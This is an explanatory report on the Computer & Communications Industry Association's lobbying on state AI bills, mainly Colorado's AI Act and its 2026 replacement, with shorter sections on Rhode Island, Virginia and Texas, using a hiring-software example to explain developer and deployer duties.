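# The Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association's lobbying on state AI laws in Colorado, New York and other states outside California

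## What CCIA is and how it lobbies state legislatures on AI

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a nonprofit trade association of technology and communications companies. It says it was founded in 1972, and it has its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA works on federal and foreign policy and also runs a State Policy Center, whose staff write to state legislators and testify at hearings. In 2025 the staff took part in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) bills in at least twelve states, including Colorado, where lawmakers were reconsidering a broad AI law from 2024, and New York, where the legislature had passed the RAISE Act on the safety of the most capable models.

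CCIA's members include several of the largest companies that build and sell AI. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges a Texas law on app stores, lists Google, Amazon and Apple as members. CCIA (2025) also named Meta as a member in a Florida case that March. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says it is a member too. Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar each have someone on the board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. Most of these firms build AI models, and all of them might use AI tools to hire people, so they have an interest in what a law requires of both sellers and buyers of AI.

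CCIA's *Team* page lists a small state staff, with a state policy director and three regional managers for the West, the South and the Northeast. AI is only part of their job. In spring 2026, CCIA's *State Center* page also carried news about an Illinois tax on digital advertising and an Alaska social media bill.

Companies of this size care what a single state does because they would like to build a product once and sell it everywhere. If one state's law covers any software that helps to rank job applicants, and another's covers only software that rejects them without human review, a firm selling such software has to work out which rules apply to which customer, and perhaps keep separate paperwork or separate versions. The industry calls this a patchwork. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a CCIA press release, quoted the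 state policy director, Megan Stokes, in favour of "a consistent national approach".

In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted 345 new technology laws across 48 states in 2025. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 AI bills that year, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's yearly review of state AI bills, *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), notes that legislators often borrow from other states. That gives a trade association a reason to fight a bill even in a state where its members do little business, because legislators in a larger state may introduce the same text the next year.

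### Bills on automated decisions and bills on frontier models

Two kinds of state bill matter most here. One regulates automated decisions about people, and the other the safety of frontier models.

Suppose the hiring-software company trains a model to rank job applicants and sells it to a hospital chain, which interviews only the top fifth. In the automated-decision bills, the software company is the **developer**, a term that also covers a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. The hospital chain, which uses the system, is the **deployer**. Choosing whom to consider for a job is a **consequential decision**, meaning one that seriously affects a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care.

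If the ranking unlawfully pushes older applicants down the list, that is **algorithmic discrimination**. The term means unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. It doesn't have to be intentional. For example, a tool that isn't given applicants' ages could still rank people lower for an early graduation date.

Bills of this kind often require an **impact assessment**, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The hospital chain's assessment would have to cover how its ranking might go wrong for some groups of applicants and what the hospital does about that. Some bills add a **private right of action**, which would let a rejected applicant sue over a violation. Without one, only a public official, usually the state attorney general, can enforce the law. Companies tend to oppose a private right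 of action strongly, because an attorney general has limited staff and has to choose cases, while thousands of people may have applied for the jobs and could sue if rejected.

Frontier-model bills instead impose obligations concerning catastrophes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and legislators define the term by measures such as the computing power used in training, the cost, or the developer's revenue. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives examples of these catastrophes, including the creation or release of weapons of mass destruction and single incidents that kill more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah all had bills on such risks in the 2026 session.

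Both kinds of law can apply to one product. The hiring software may run on a frontier model that the software company rents from a large AI laboratory. An automated-decision law would then apply to the software company and the hospital, and would concern whether applicants were treated fairly. The laboratory's duties would come from a frontier-model law and would concern whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

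### CCIA's general principles

In its 2025 landscape report, CCIA argued that state lawmakers should prefer flexible AI frameworks to detailed rules, and that liability should fall on the party best placed to prevent the harm. Both principles appeared earlier in CCIA's *Understanding AI* (2023), a guide for policymakers that explains the reasoning at more length.

In the guide, CCIA argued for flexible rules on the grounds that AI is a family of technologies with very different uses, and that rules written for one may do harm when applied to another. It wanted stricter safeguards for higher-stakes uses. It said, for example, that a system that moves pallets around a warehouse needs far less transparency than one that makes lending decisions. It cited as a model the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a federal guide to identifying and managing risks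 that does not prescribe particular mechanisms. CCIA also wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, so the officials who already handle housing discrimination would also handle it when an AI system discriminates.

CCIA argues in the guide that discrimination that is illegal when a person does it is also illegal when a machine does it, so legislators should apply existing laws before writing new ones for AI. A separate AI statute might also give companies a legal reason to prefer human decisions to automated ones, or the reverse, regardless of which treats people better. CCIA acknowledges that new laws may be needed where AI raises a distinct problem or existing law fails.

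CCIA and supporters of the bills mainly disagree about whether existing law fails, and the hiring example shows why this is hard to settle. An older applicant whom the hospital never interviews can already bring an age discrimination claim, but she may not know that software ranked her, let alone how. Existing law is mostly enforced after the harm, when someone complains. An impact assessment is supposed to find the problem earlier and leave a written record. CCIA sees this as the sort of prescribed procedure that can burden a harmless system as heavily as a dangerous one, while supporters see it as what existing law lacks.

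CCIA is less hostile to automated-decision laws than it may first appear. The guide called for regulation to "focus on high impact decisions where AI plays a crucial role", which is close to the idea of a consequential decision. It also asked lawmakers to distinguish systems that contribute to a decision from those that decide without human review. This distinction can determine whether a law covers a tool. If a hospital recruiter reads a tool's ranking of applicants and then chooses whom to interview, a law that covers contributing factors applies to the tool, but a law limited to fully automated decisions does not.

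Applying the liability principle depends on deciding who is best placed. CCIA's guide divided responsibility among the company that trains a model, the business that operates it, the user and the provider of computing power. The guide says the computing provider should generally bear none. If a developer intentionally builds a model to rank people of color as less creditworthy, the operator should not be the only one held responsible; the developer should be too. If a user tells an AI system to write something defamatory, the operator should not be liable. CCIA repeated in 2025 that developers and deployers should not be held responsible for users' harmful acts, nor users for flaws that someone intentionally built into the model.

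These cases are easy because in each of them somebody meant to do wrong. The hiring tool is harder because neither party wanted the problem and either could have caught it. The software company chose the training data and could have tested the ranking on different groups before selling the tool. The hospital chain knows who applied, and it set the cut-off at the top fifth. The guide does allow that a developer may be accountable for defects "inherent to the design", which could include accidental bias, but its only example is a deliberate defect. So the principle does not show legislators how to divide the duty in the situation that automated-decision bills mostly exist to address.

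### Letters, testimony and veto requests

CCIA's most basic tool is a letter or written comments in its own name. In January 2026, just before Florida's legislative session, CCIA announced a letter opposing a proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, SB 482 (CCIA, 2026). It objected to the bill's chatbot provisions and to what it called vague definitions of AI. Staff also testify at committee hearings, where legislators can question them. If a bill passes anyway, CCIA may write to ask the governor to veto it.

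CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad 2026 AI bill, in comments for a committee hearing on 4 March, Broadband Breakfast reported. On 7 May Kyle Sepe, a CCIA state policy manager, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

CCIA also signs coalition letters with other organisations. These are weaker evidence of its views, because a signature shows that CCIA agreed with a letter, not that it wrote the letter. In Massachusetts in 2025, for example, CCIA joined a letter opposing two bills on the right of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their name and likeness). Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, led the letter, but any of the signatories may have contributed its arguments. CCIA has four state policy posts to cover fifty legislatures, so it probably relies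 on allies' drafting some of the time.

In its letters, CCIA usually opposes a bill, seeks amendments or supports it. It joined a coalition letter on California's SB 53 that took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning that the signatories offered to drop their opposition in return for changes. CCIA's favourite example of amendment is New Hampshire, where it opposed the first draft of a bill on chatbot liability, worked with legislators to remove the private right of action, and then backed the amendments. It presented this as a model for Connecticut and Florida in the one-page summary of its report *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025). CCIA also supports bills outright, as in September 2026, when it led a letter requesting the signature of California's AB 1766. In spring 2026 it "raised concerns" about AI bills in Florida, Illinois and South Carolina, a vaguer position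 that leaves open whether any amendment would be enough.

### Where CCIA was active in 2025

The 2025 landscape report ends with a table of CCIA's AI filings for the year. Outside California it covers eleven states.

| State | Bills | Dates in 2025 | What CCIA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 25B-004 | 27 Aug | Testified on AI bills in the special session |
| Georgia | HB 566, SB 218 | 28 Feb, 3 Mar, 2 Apr | Comments and testimony against a digital replica bill |
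| Maine | LD 1727 | 30 Apr | Comments against chatbot liability |
| Maryland | HB 823, SB 1025, HB 1407 | 17, 18 and 27 Feb, 7 Mar | Comments and testimony on training data and digital replicas |
| Massachusetts | H 1615, H 1751 | 15 July | Coalition letter against right of publicity bills |
| Montana | SB 452, HB 513 | 28 Feb, 1 and 29 Apr | Comments and a letter to leadership on digital replica and AI bills |
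| Nevada | SB 199 | 2 Apr | Comments against an AI bill |
| New Hampshire | SB 263 | 9 Apr, 20 May | Opposed the first draft, then supported amendments |
| New Mexico | HB 221 | 14 Feb | Comments against a digital replica bill |
| New York | A 3411, S 6953, S 7892 | 12, 19 and 28 May, 3 and 13 June | Comments in opposition and a veto request, on topics including frontier models |
| Virginia | HB 2462, SB 1161 | 24 Jan, 17 Feb | Comments and testimony against bills on digital replicas and AI transparency |

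Digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness) or the closely related right of publicity come up in six of the eleven states. Only Colorado's row clearly concerns automated decisions about people, through the bill that postponed the state's 2024 AI Act. The report also sorts state AI bills into six types, from safety guardrails to study groups, none of which is for automated decisions.

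The two Virginia bills in the table are separate from HB 2094, which the state's legislature also considered in 2025. HB 2094 dealt with high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Texas has no row in the table and appears in the report only through HB 3808, an example of a bill to set up a study group.

The table is not a complete record of CCIA's activity. It is dated 21 August 2025, but the Colorado testimony is from 27 August. Its bill numbers do not always match those elsewhere in the report. For example, the New Hampshire chatbot bill is SB 263 in the table but HB 143 elsewhere. The California row omits SB 53, although CCIA describes joining a coalition letter on that bill in the same report. The absence of Texas and Virginia's HB 2094 therefore does not prove that CCIA stayed silent on them.

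## Colorado: the 2024 AI Act, its delay and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, became law in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, a court order in April 2026 barred the attorney general from enforcing it, and in May 2026 a narrower law, SB 26-189, replaced it. CCIA signed coalition letters about the Act in 2024 and 2025, testified on a bill to rewrite it, and backed the postponement in its own name. In 2026 it commented on the rules for the new law.

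### What SB 24-205 required

The Act covered high-risk AI systems, so it would have applied to the hiring software described earlier, whose ranking determines whom the hospital chain interviews. The software company and the hospital chain would both have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. The software company might have tested the ranking on applicants of different ages before selling the software. The hospital chain might have compared the ages of its applicants with the ages of those it interviewed.

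The Act also prescribed procedures, which thirteen labor, civil rights and consumer groups described in *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a presentation that asked for a stronger law. The hospital would have had to tell applicants in advance that it was using the software and what part the software played. It would have needed an impact assessment that also covered the system's performance and its monitoring after deployment. A rejected applicant could have obtained an explanation of the principal reasons and appealed to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements. Companies had a right to cure violations, and small businesses (the threshold was fifty employees) were partly exempt.

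The duty of care was in one respect weaker than existing law. The thirteen groups pointed out that existing law prohibits discrimination even when someone took care to prevent it, and they feared that a duty of care would signal a laxer standard for software. For example, a hospital could have tested its tool properly and complied with the Act but still lost a discrimination case.

### The coalition letter of May 2024

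CCIA's earliest known action on the Act came after Governor Jared Polis had signed it. On 24 May 2024, it and fifteen other organizations, including TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Colorado Hospital Association, signed the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). They asked Polis, who had expressed reservations in his signing statement, to use the time before the law took effect to amend it, and they suggested an interim task force.

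The signatories complained that the bill had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks. Its sponsors had tried to pass the same text as Connecticut's SB 2, so Colorado groups often had to watch the amendments in Connecticut to learn what their own bill would contain a week or two later. SB 2 then failed, which in the signatories' view made Colorado an outlier. They also objected that the attorney general's broad rulemaking power added to the uncertainty. They argued that existing employment, discrimination and defamation laws already protected Coloradans, whatever technology a company used.

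It is hard to tell how much of this came from CCIA. The letter ends with a sample of what industry had told legislators during the session, which includes documents from TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the hospital association but nothing from CCIA. The signatories also warned that "a delayed implementation date will not minimize the risks" to Colorado businesses.

### Why the first attempt to amend the Act failed

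In spring 2025 legislators considered SB 25-318, which would have amended the Act. David Stauss (2025), a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, said it failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model's use after its release. In the hiring case, the hospital could say it bought a finished product and cannot inspect the training data. The software company could reply that it did not choose the applicants or tell the hospital to interview only the top fifth. Each would want the other to do the assessment and be responsible for the result.

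Attorney General Phil Weiser sided with the deployers on impact assessments. In his 5 May testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he argued that responsibility for them should fall on developers, who build products for expected uses that could lead to discrimination. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions. He also wanted to exempt startups, such as companies no more than five years old with at most $10 million in capital raised and $5 million in revenue.

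Weiser recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix the bill before the session ended, partly because so many kinds of organizations deploy AI that policing their duties would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He also thought the 2024 bill had moved too fast, and that Colorado risked a competitive disadvantage if it acted before anyone had found a workable model. He would have preferred a national law, but Congress had shown it could not produce one.

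CCIA's table of its 2025 filings lists nothing on SB 25-318, so its position on this split is unknown. Weiser's plan would have moved work from the hospital to the software company, and several of CCIA's largest members build AI. A delay could therefore appeal to people who wanted quite different laws afterward.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to revisit the Act. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of the original law, introduced SB25B-004, which supporters called the AI Sunshine Act. As introduced, it would have replaced the 2024 Act entirely. According to the ACLU of Colorado, people would learn when and how a system affected important decisions about them, and could correct inaccurate data. Developers would share responsibility with deployers when a system led to a violation of existing law, unless the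 developer could show that the deployer had misused the system.

The Senate business committee considered this bill on 21 August. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) records that Aodhan Downey, CCIA's state policy manager for the West, "testified to amend the bill", but not which amendments he wanted. TechNet, the Colorado Chamber and two state offices took the same position, while NetChoice, another technology trade group, opposed the bill. The committee approved it by four votes to three.

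On the same day, Downey also signed TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter from a coalition of mostly free-market policy groups. It instead asked the state to postpone the Act from February 2026 until August 2027. The delay would have given the next legislative session time to debate changes and the attorney general time to write detailed rules.

Legislators dropped Rodriguez's rewrite within the week. The version of SB25B-004 that both chambers had passed by 26 August only moved the 2024 Act's start to 30 June 2026, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The next day, Downey (2025) wrote to Polis on CCIA's behalf to support the bill. He thanked legislators for more time to work on a law that "would have placed an immense burden on all businesses in Colorado" and asked for CCIA to be included in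 the talks. Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

CCIA sought changes to the rewrite in the AI Sunshine Act and endorsed what was left of the bill after legislators had removed the rewrite. It did not support the AI Sunshine Act itself, though the bill number might suggest it did. CCIA's table of filings dates its Colorado testimony to 27 August, the date of the letter, but the committee heard Downey on 21 August. The letter names no provision of the 2024 Act that CCIA wanted to change, so it shows little beyond support for delay.

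### The case for delay

The coalition argued in its August letter that the Act was unclear and costly, that state leaders already wanted to revise it, and that existing law would protect people in the meantime. If so, a short pause would do little harm and might lead to a better law.

To support their claim about clarity, the signatories cited a state task force that had found that the terms "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" needed clarification. The thirteen public interest groups agreed that the law needed changes, but they wanted many of those changes to make it stricter, including a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems and a private right of action. They added that several provisions industry disliked were already compromises, and that they would push for more if legislators reopened them. More time would not necessarily produce a clearer law, since the two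 sides disagreed about what the law should do.

The coalition letter warned that paperwork and appeals could overwhelm hiring workflows, but it cited only unnamed legal experts and gave no figures. The worry is partly reasonable, because a hospital that rejects thousands of applicants might face many appeals, and Weiser also thought impact assessments could be costly for deployers. But CCIA's phrase "all businesses" went too far, because the Act applied to consequential decisions and partly exempted small firms. Stauss recalled that critics had first attacked the bill as "incredibly business-friendly", before startups and venture capitalists turned against it.

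The most important question is whether existing law was enough, because if it was not, people would go without protection during the pause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) opposed HB 25B-1008, a rival bill in the special session that would have repealed the Act and restated that discrimination law applies to businesses using AI. EPIC said this offered "no real protections". The industry letters contain no answer to the thirteen groups' further point that companies have incentives to hide their use of such systems, so a rejected applicant may never suspect that she has a claim.

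When legislators chose to wait, they already had an alternative, the AI Sunshine Act. According to EPIC, unions and public interest groups had negotiated the bill since 2024 with small businesses, banks, hospitals and schools in the state. David Seligman of Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, said in the ACLU's announcement that the bill was "not the final word" but was an important step.

Later events partly support the case for delay. The governor's working group spent about six months on a new framework, and the resulting law passed almost unanimously. It's hard to credit the extra time alone, because the negotiators also faced a June start date and, by April, a federal lawsuit. The delay also postponed applicants' rights to notice and correction. The AI Sunshine Act would have started in February 2026, and its replacement provides similar rights eleven months later.

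### The xAI lawsuit and the halt to enforcement

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views. It also relied on due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side two weeks later, but CCIA was not a party to the case.

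An agreement and a court order stopped enforcement. On 24 April Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case. According to the motion, which Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes, Weiser did not intend to enforce the Act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished making rules. A magistrate judge granted a revised version of the motion three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation. The judge did not decide whether the Act was constitutional.

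### What SB 26-189 changed

Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, less than two weeks before the session ended. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association testified for it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the final votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May. It passed faster than the 2024 bill, which the industry coalition had called rushed, but this time much of the bargaining had happened before the bill was introduced.

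The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which covers the Senate hearing on 5 May, does not list CCIA among the speakers. CCIA does not appear to have published a letter on the bill while legislators were considering it.

The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores or rankings for use in decisions about people. The law applies when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

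| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developer and deployer | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Explanation of the principal reasons | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role |
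| Human review | Appeal, with exceptions | Review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Small businesses | Partial exemption | No exemption by size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) largely exempts hospitals, but not when they make employment decisions, so the hospital chain would still have to comply. The software company must give the hospital chain a description of the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, with instructions for monitoring and human review. Neither company has to test the ranking for age bias.

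Suppose the tool ranks an applicant low because of her early graduation date. She will learn that software played a part, and can ask which product it was and what kinds of data it used. She can have the date corrected if it is wrong, but the law does not require companies to correct scores or predictions. If the date is right, her better option is to ask for human review by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and does not simply default to the ranking.

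The law also partly settles the dispute between developers and deployers. If the applicant sues under existing state discrimination law, the court divides liability between the two companies according to their relative fault. The software company is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed, documented or contracted for, or that meet similar tests. It sold the tool to rank applicants, so it could share the blame. This replaces a duty to prevent the harm with a way of dividing responsibility afterwards. The applicant still has to discover the discrimination and bring the case, and the law gives her no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before acting, if it can be fixed.

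### CCIA and the 2026 rules

On 13 July 2026, before Attorney General Weiser drafted his rules, Downey sent him ten pages of comments on CCIA's behalf. The industry coalition had complained about the attorney general's rulemaking power in 2024. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) asked him to use that power extensively, mostly to narrow the law, and did not ask for another delay.

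CCIA mainly objected to the phrase "materially influence". Under the law, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. CCIA wanted clear presumptions that general-purpose tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision. In hiring, it said, a tool that ranks applicants would clearly count if only the top-ranked get interviews, but a tool that drafts an interview summary would not count if a manager reviews the summary afresh alongside their own notes.

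By CCIA's own account, then, the law should cover the hospital's software as the hospital now uses it. The answer could change if a recruiter read the ranking together with the application forms and sometimes interviewed people from further down the list. CCIA proposed asking whether other factors carry comparable weight, and whether the result would stay the same in most cases without the tool. The hospital could answer yes to both in good faith and conclude that it owes applicants no notice, and nobody outside the hospital could check. The thirteen public interest groups had warned of this, citing a study showing that companies had almost totally ignored a New York City hiring ordinance limited to tools that effectively replace or dominate human judgment.

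CCIA also wanted safe harbors for companies that follow substantially similar rules elsewhere, particularly on material influence. But California's threshold differs from Colorado's, because its rules apply only where a business decides without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If Colorado treated the two as equivalent, a tool whose output a recruiter properly reviews might fall outside Colorado's law.

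CCIA also argued that notices about routine matters such as shift assignments would take resources away from people who had lost a job or been turned down for one. It asked for rules confirming that human reviewers need not repeat the whole analysis, and that companies need not offer unlimited fresh review of high-volume, low-stakes decisions. It objected to the law's limits on indemnification, which void contract terms that would make, for example, a hospital cover a software company's liability for the software company's own discriminatory acts. CCIA said these limits conflict with standard commercial contracts.

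Weiser's department published draft rules on 11 August, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. CCIA does not appear to have published comments on either draft. Other business groups asked for more time, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wanted the rules' obligations to begin at least twelve months after the final version (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, which the Chamber thought too vague to plan around. EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

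The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt the required rules by then. Enforcement may come later because the April court order also covers any replacement law from the 2026 session, including SB 26-189. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request.

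## Bills in other states: Rhode Island, Virginia, Texas and New Hampshire

Before 2026, CCIA objected to few particular provisions in its letters on Colorado, but it was more specific in other states. In a letter to Rhode Island legislators on 15 February, CCIA (2024) set out what it disliked and what it could accept in an automated-decision bill much like Colorado's. Its main complaint, in that letter and in later ones to other states, was that the bills would cover too many systems.

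### Rhode Island's H 7521

Representative Jacquelyn Baginski introduced H 7521 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required yearly impact assessments from both the hospital chain and the software company in the earlier example, and required the hospital chain to tell applicants about the tool. It was stricter than Colorado's 2024 law in one respect, because it banned deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination even if they had taken reasonable care to prevent it. In its letter, CCIA objected to letting individuals enforce this ban, but not to the ban itself.

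CCIA argued that the term "consequential decision" was so broad that it could capture "everything from spreadsheets to automated cameras". But the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7521* (2024) covered a tool only if it used AI and someone had built and marketed it, or modified it, specifically to make consequential decisions or be a controlling factor in them. It would not cover an ordinary spreadsheet, even if a recruiter kept applicants' details in it. It might cover a camera system sold to catch students cheating in exams, because the bill listed detecting cheating as a consequential decision.

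CCIA could have made a better case from parts of the definition that it did not quote. The list of consequential decisions included the automated allocation of tasks at work and ended with "access to benefits or services", which might cover almost any business. The decision still had to have a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on someone's life, but a court could read "material" loosely. CCIA's own list of everyday algorithms put spam filters and smartwatches next to plagiarism scans and the pre-authorization of medical insurance. Pre-authorization is probably not low-risk for patients, since an insurer may refuse to pay for their treatment.

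The letter also objected on privacy grounds, saying companies would have to collect much more information from consumers when other rules press them to collect less. The bill required an analysis of possible adverse effects by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, though it did not order anyone to collect data. A hospital that never asks applicants about their race would struggle to measure whether its tool ranks applicants of one race lower. It could ask, estimate race from other data, or write a less useful analysis without measurements. The requirement is therefore in tension with collecting less data, though CCIA did not explain how.

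CCIA's claim about trade secrets is weaker. It said that the assessments would require companies to "divulge a vast amount of proprietary information" and could help bad actors circumvent the tools. H 7521 required companies to keep their assessments for two years, not to publish them. The software company had to describe the tool's limitations and training data to the hospital chain, but it could leave out trade secrets. Companies only had to publish a summary of which types of tool they used or sold and how they managed the risk of discrimination. The Narragansett Bay Commission (2024), a public wastewater agency, still feared that a public policy on its tools could help bad actors.

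Finally, CCIA predicted "speculative claims" if individuals could sue. The bill let them sue only deployers, required them to prove that the tool's discrimination had caused them actual harm, and set no minimum award. A speculative claim would therefore probably fail, but the deployer would still have to pay lawyers to defeat it, and would have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers too if it lost. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 24-H 7521* (2024) supported the bill partly because individuals could seek recourse.

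CCIA agreed that companies should assess automated systems whose decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual". It wanted the attorney general and local solicitors to enforce the law, and it welcomed a 45-day period for companies to cure violations. On the day of the hearing, the committee held H 7521 for further study, and the bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *RI H7521* (2024).

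### A narrower bill two weeks later

On 29 February Baginski introduced a second bill, H 7786, which met most of CCIA's demands.

| | H 7521 | What CCIA wanted | H 7786 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | A long list, ending with access to "benefits or services" | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with legal or similarly significant effects, in seven areas |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets exempt from the developer's statement to deployers | Protection for trade secrets | Assessments confidential and trade secrets exempt |
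| Private lawsuits | Allowed against deployers | None | None |
| Time to cure violations | 45 days | 45 days | Not specified |

In a letter on 28 March, CCIA (2024) called the new definitions overly broad and said they could seemingly cover applications as minor as spell-check. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7786* (2024), which covered only systems developed or modified to make decisions about matters such as jobs, credit or housing.

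CCIA also asked legislators to remove a requirement that developers evaluate their designs for possible unlawful bias. It called this "effectively impossible" because developers cannot predict every use of a general-purpose tool, citing Meta's open-weight model LLaMA as an example. But the requirement covered only the *intended* use, and the bill defined a developer as a company that builds or modifies a system for consequential decisions. If the hiring-software company had adapted LLaMA to rank applicants, that company, not Meta, would have had to do the evaluation.

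The second letter makes CCIA's concessions in the first look less firm. Once a bill contained the narrower test and left out private lawsuits, CCIA raised concerns about the developer's duties instead. However, it had not promised to support such a bill, and it did not formally oppose the bills in either letter.

### Virginia: HB 2094 and HB 713

Virginia nearly became the second state, after Colorado, to have a broad law on high-risk AI. In February 2025, the legislature passed HB 2094, which followed Colorado's law in placing duties on both developers and deployers. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, saying that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would be especially hard on small firms and startups.

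Other business groups had lobbied against HB 2094. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin for a veto on 19 February, arguing that nobody had properly analyzed how its liability and impact assessment requirements would affect smaller businesses. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payment companies, opposed the bill in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB 2094. CCIA does not appear to have published anything on the bill, although it was active in Richmond that session on digital replicas and AI transparency. It may have left the opposition to other groups or lobbied privately.

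CCIA did oppose a Virginia bill the next year. HB 713, the Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required companies to disclose the names of their models, the developer, the training data and other technical information. In a letter to a House committee on 13 February, CCIA (2026) said that this would expose trade secrets. The objection is stronger for training data than for model names, which are hardly secret, because a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed list of data sources. CCIA did not say whether the bill required such a list or only a summary of the kinds of data used, which would reveal much less.

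The bill would also have created an enforcement fund for harms from "AI system misuse, bias, and workforce disruption". CCIA complained that "workforce disruption" was undefined, so companies could not know what would count as a violation. It added that employers rarely cut jobs for a single reason, so it would be hard to prove that the cause was AI and not, say, a fall in demand. That difficulty would be serious if the bill penalized layoffs, but CCIA itself described workforce disruption as part of the fund's purpose and pointed to no provision that made it unlawful.

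CCIA said the bill would stop developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that an AI system had caused the harm, and that this would "impose strict liability for harms caused by AI, regardless of fault". Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, but removing one defense doesn't normally create that kind of liability.

If a patient sued one of the chain's hospitals for negligence after receiving too high a drug dose suggested by AI, she would still have to prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured her. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that the software chose the dose, but it might win by showing that it had tested the software and had a pharmacist check each suggestion. Prosecutors would likewise still have to prove whatever intent the offense requires. CCIA would be right if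 the bill also removed the need to prove fault, or prevented companies from disputing that their own conduct caused the harm, but CCIA cited no such provision.

CCIA also wanted a later start than July 2027, which it counted as eighteen months away. It is unclear what became of HB 713.

### Texas: from HB 1709 to HB 149

Texas legislators also began with a broad bill, HB 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. It was modeled on Colorado's law but went further by letting individuals sue, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, an analysis by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. The sponsor then replaced it with a much narrower bill, HB 149. The governor signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025 (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025).

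HB 149 mostly bans particular kinds of misconduct. Companies may not develop or deploy AI systems to incite self-harm or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce these bans. Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* (2025) lists penalties from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one.

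In the hiring example, the software company would break the law if it deliberately ranked older applicants lower. If its model learned to do this from graduation dates without anyone noticing, the company would not break the law, because HB 149 requires intent and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove it. The hospital chain would not have to assess the tool for this problem either.

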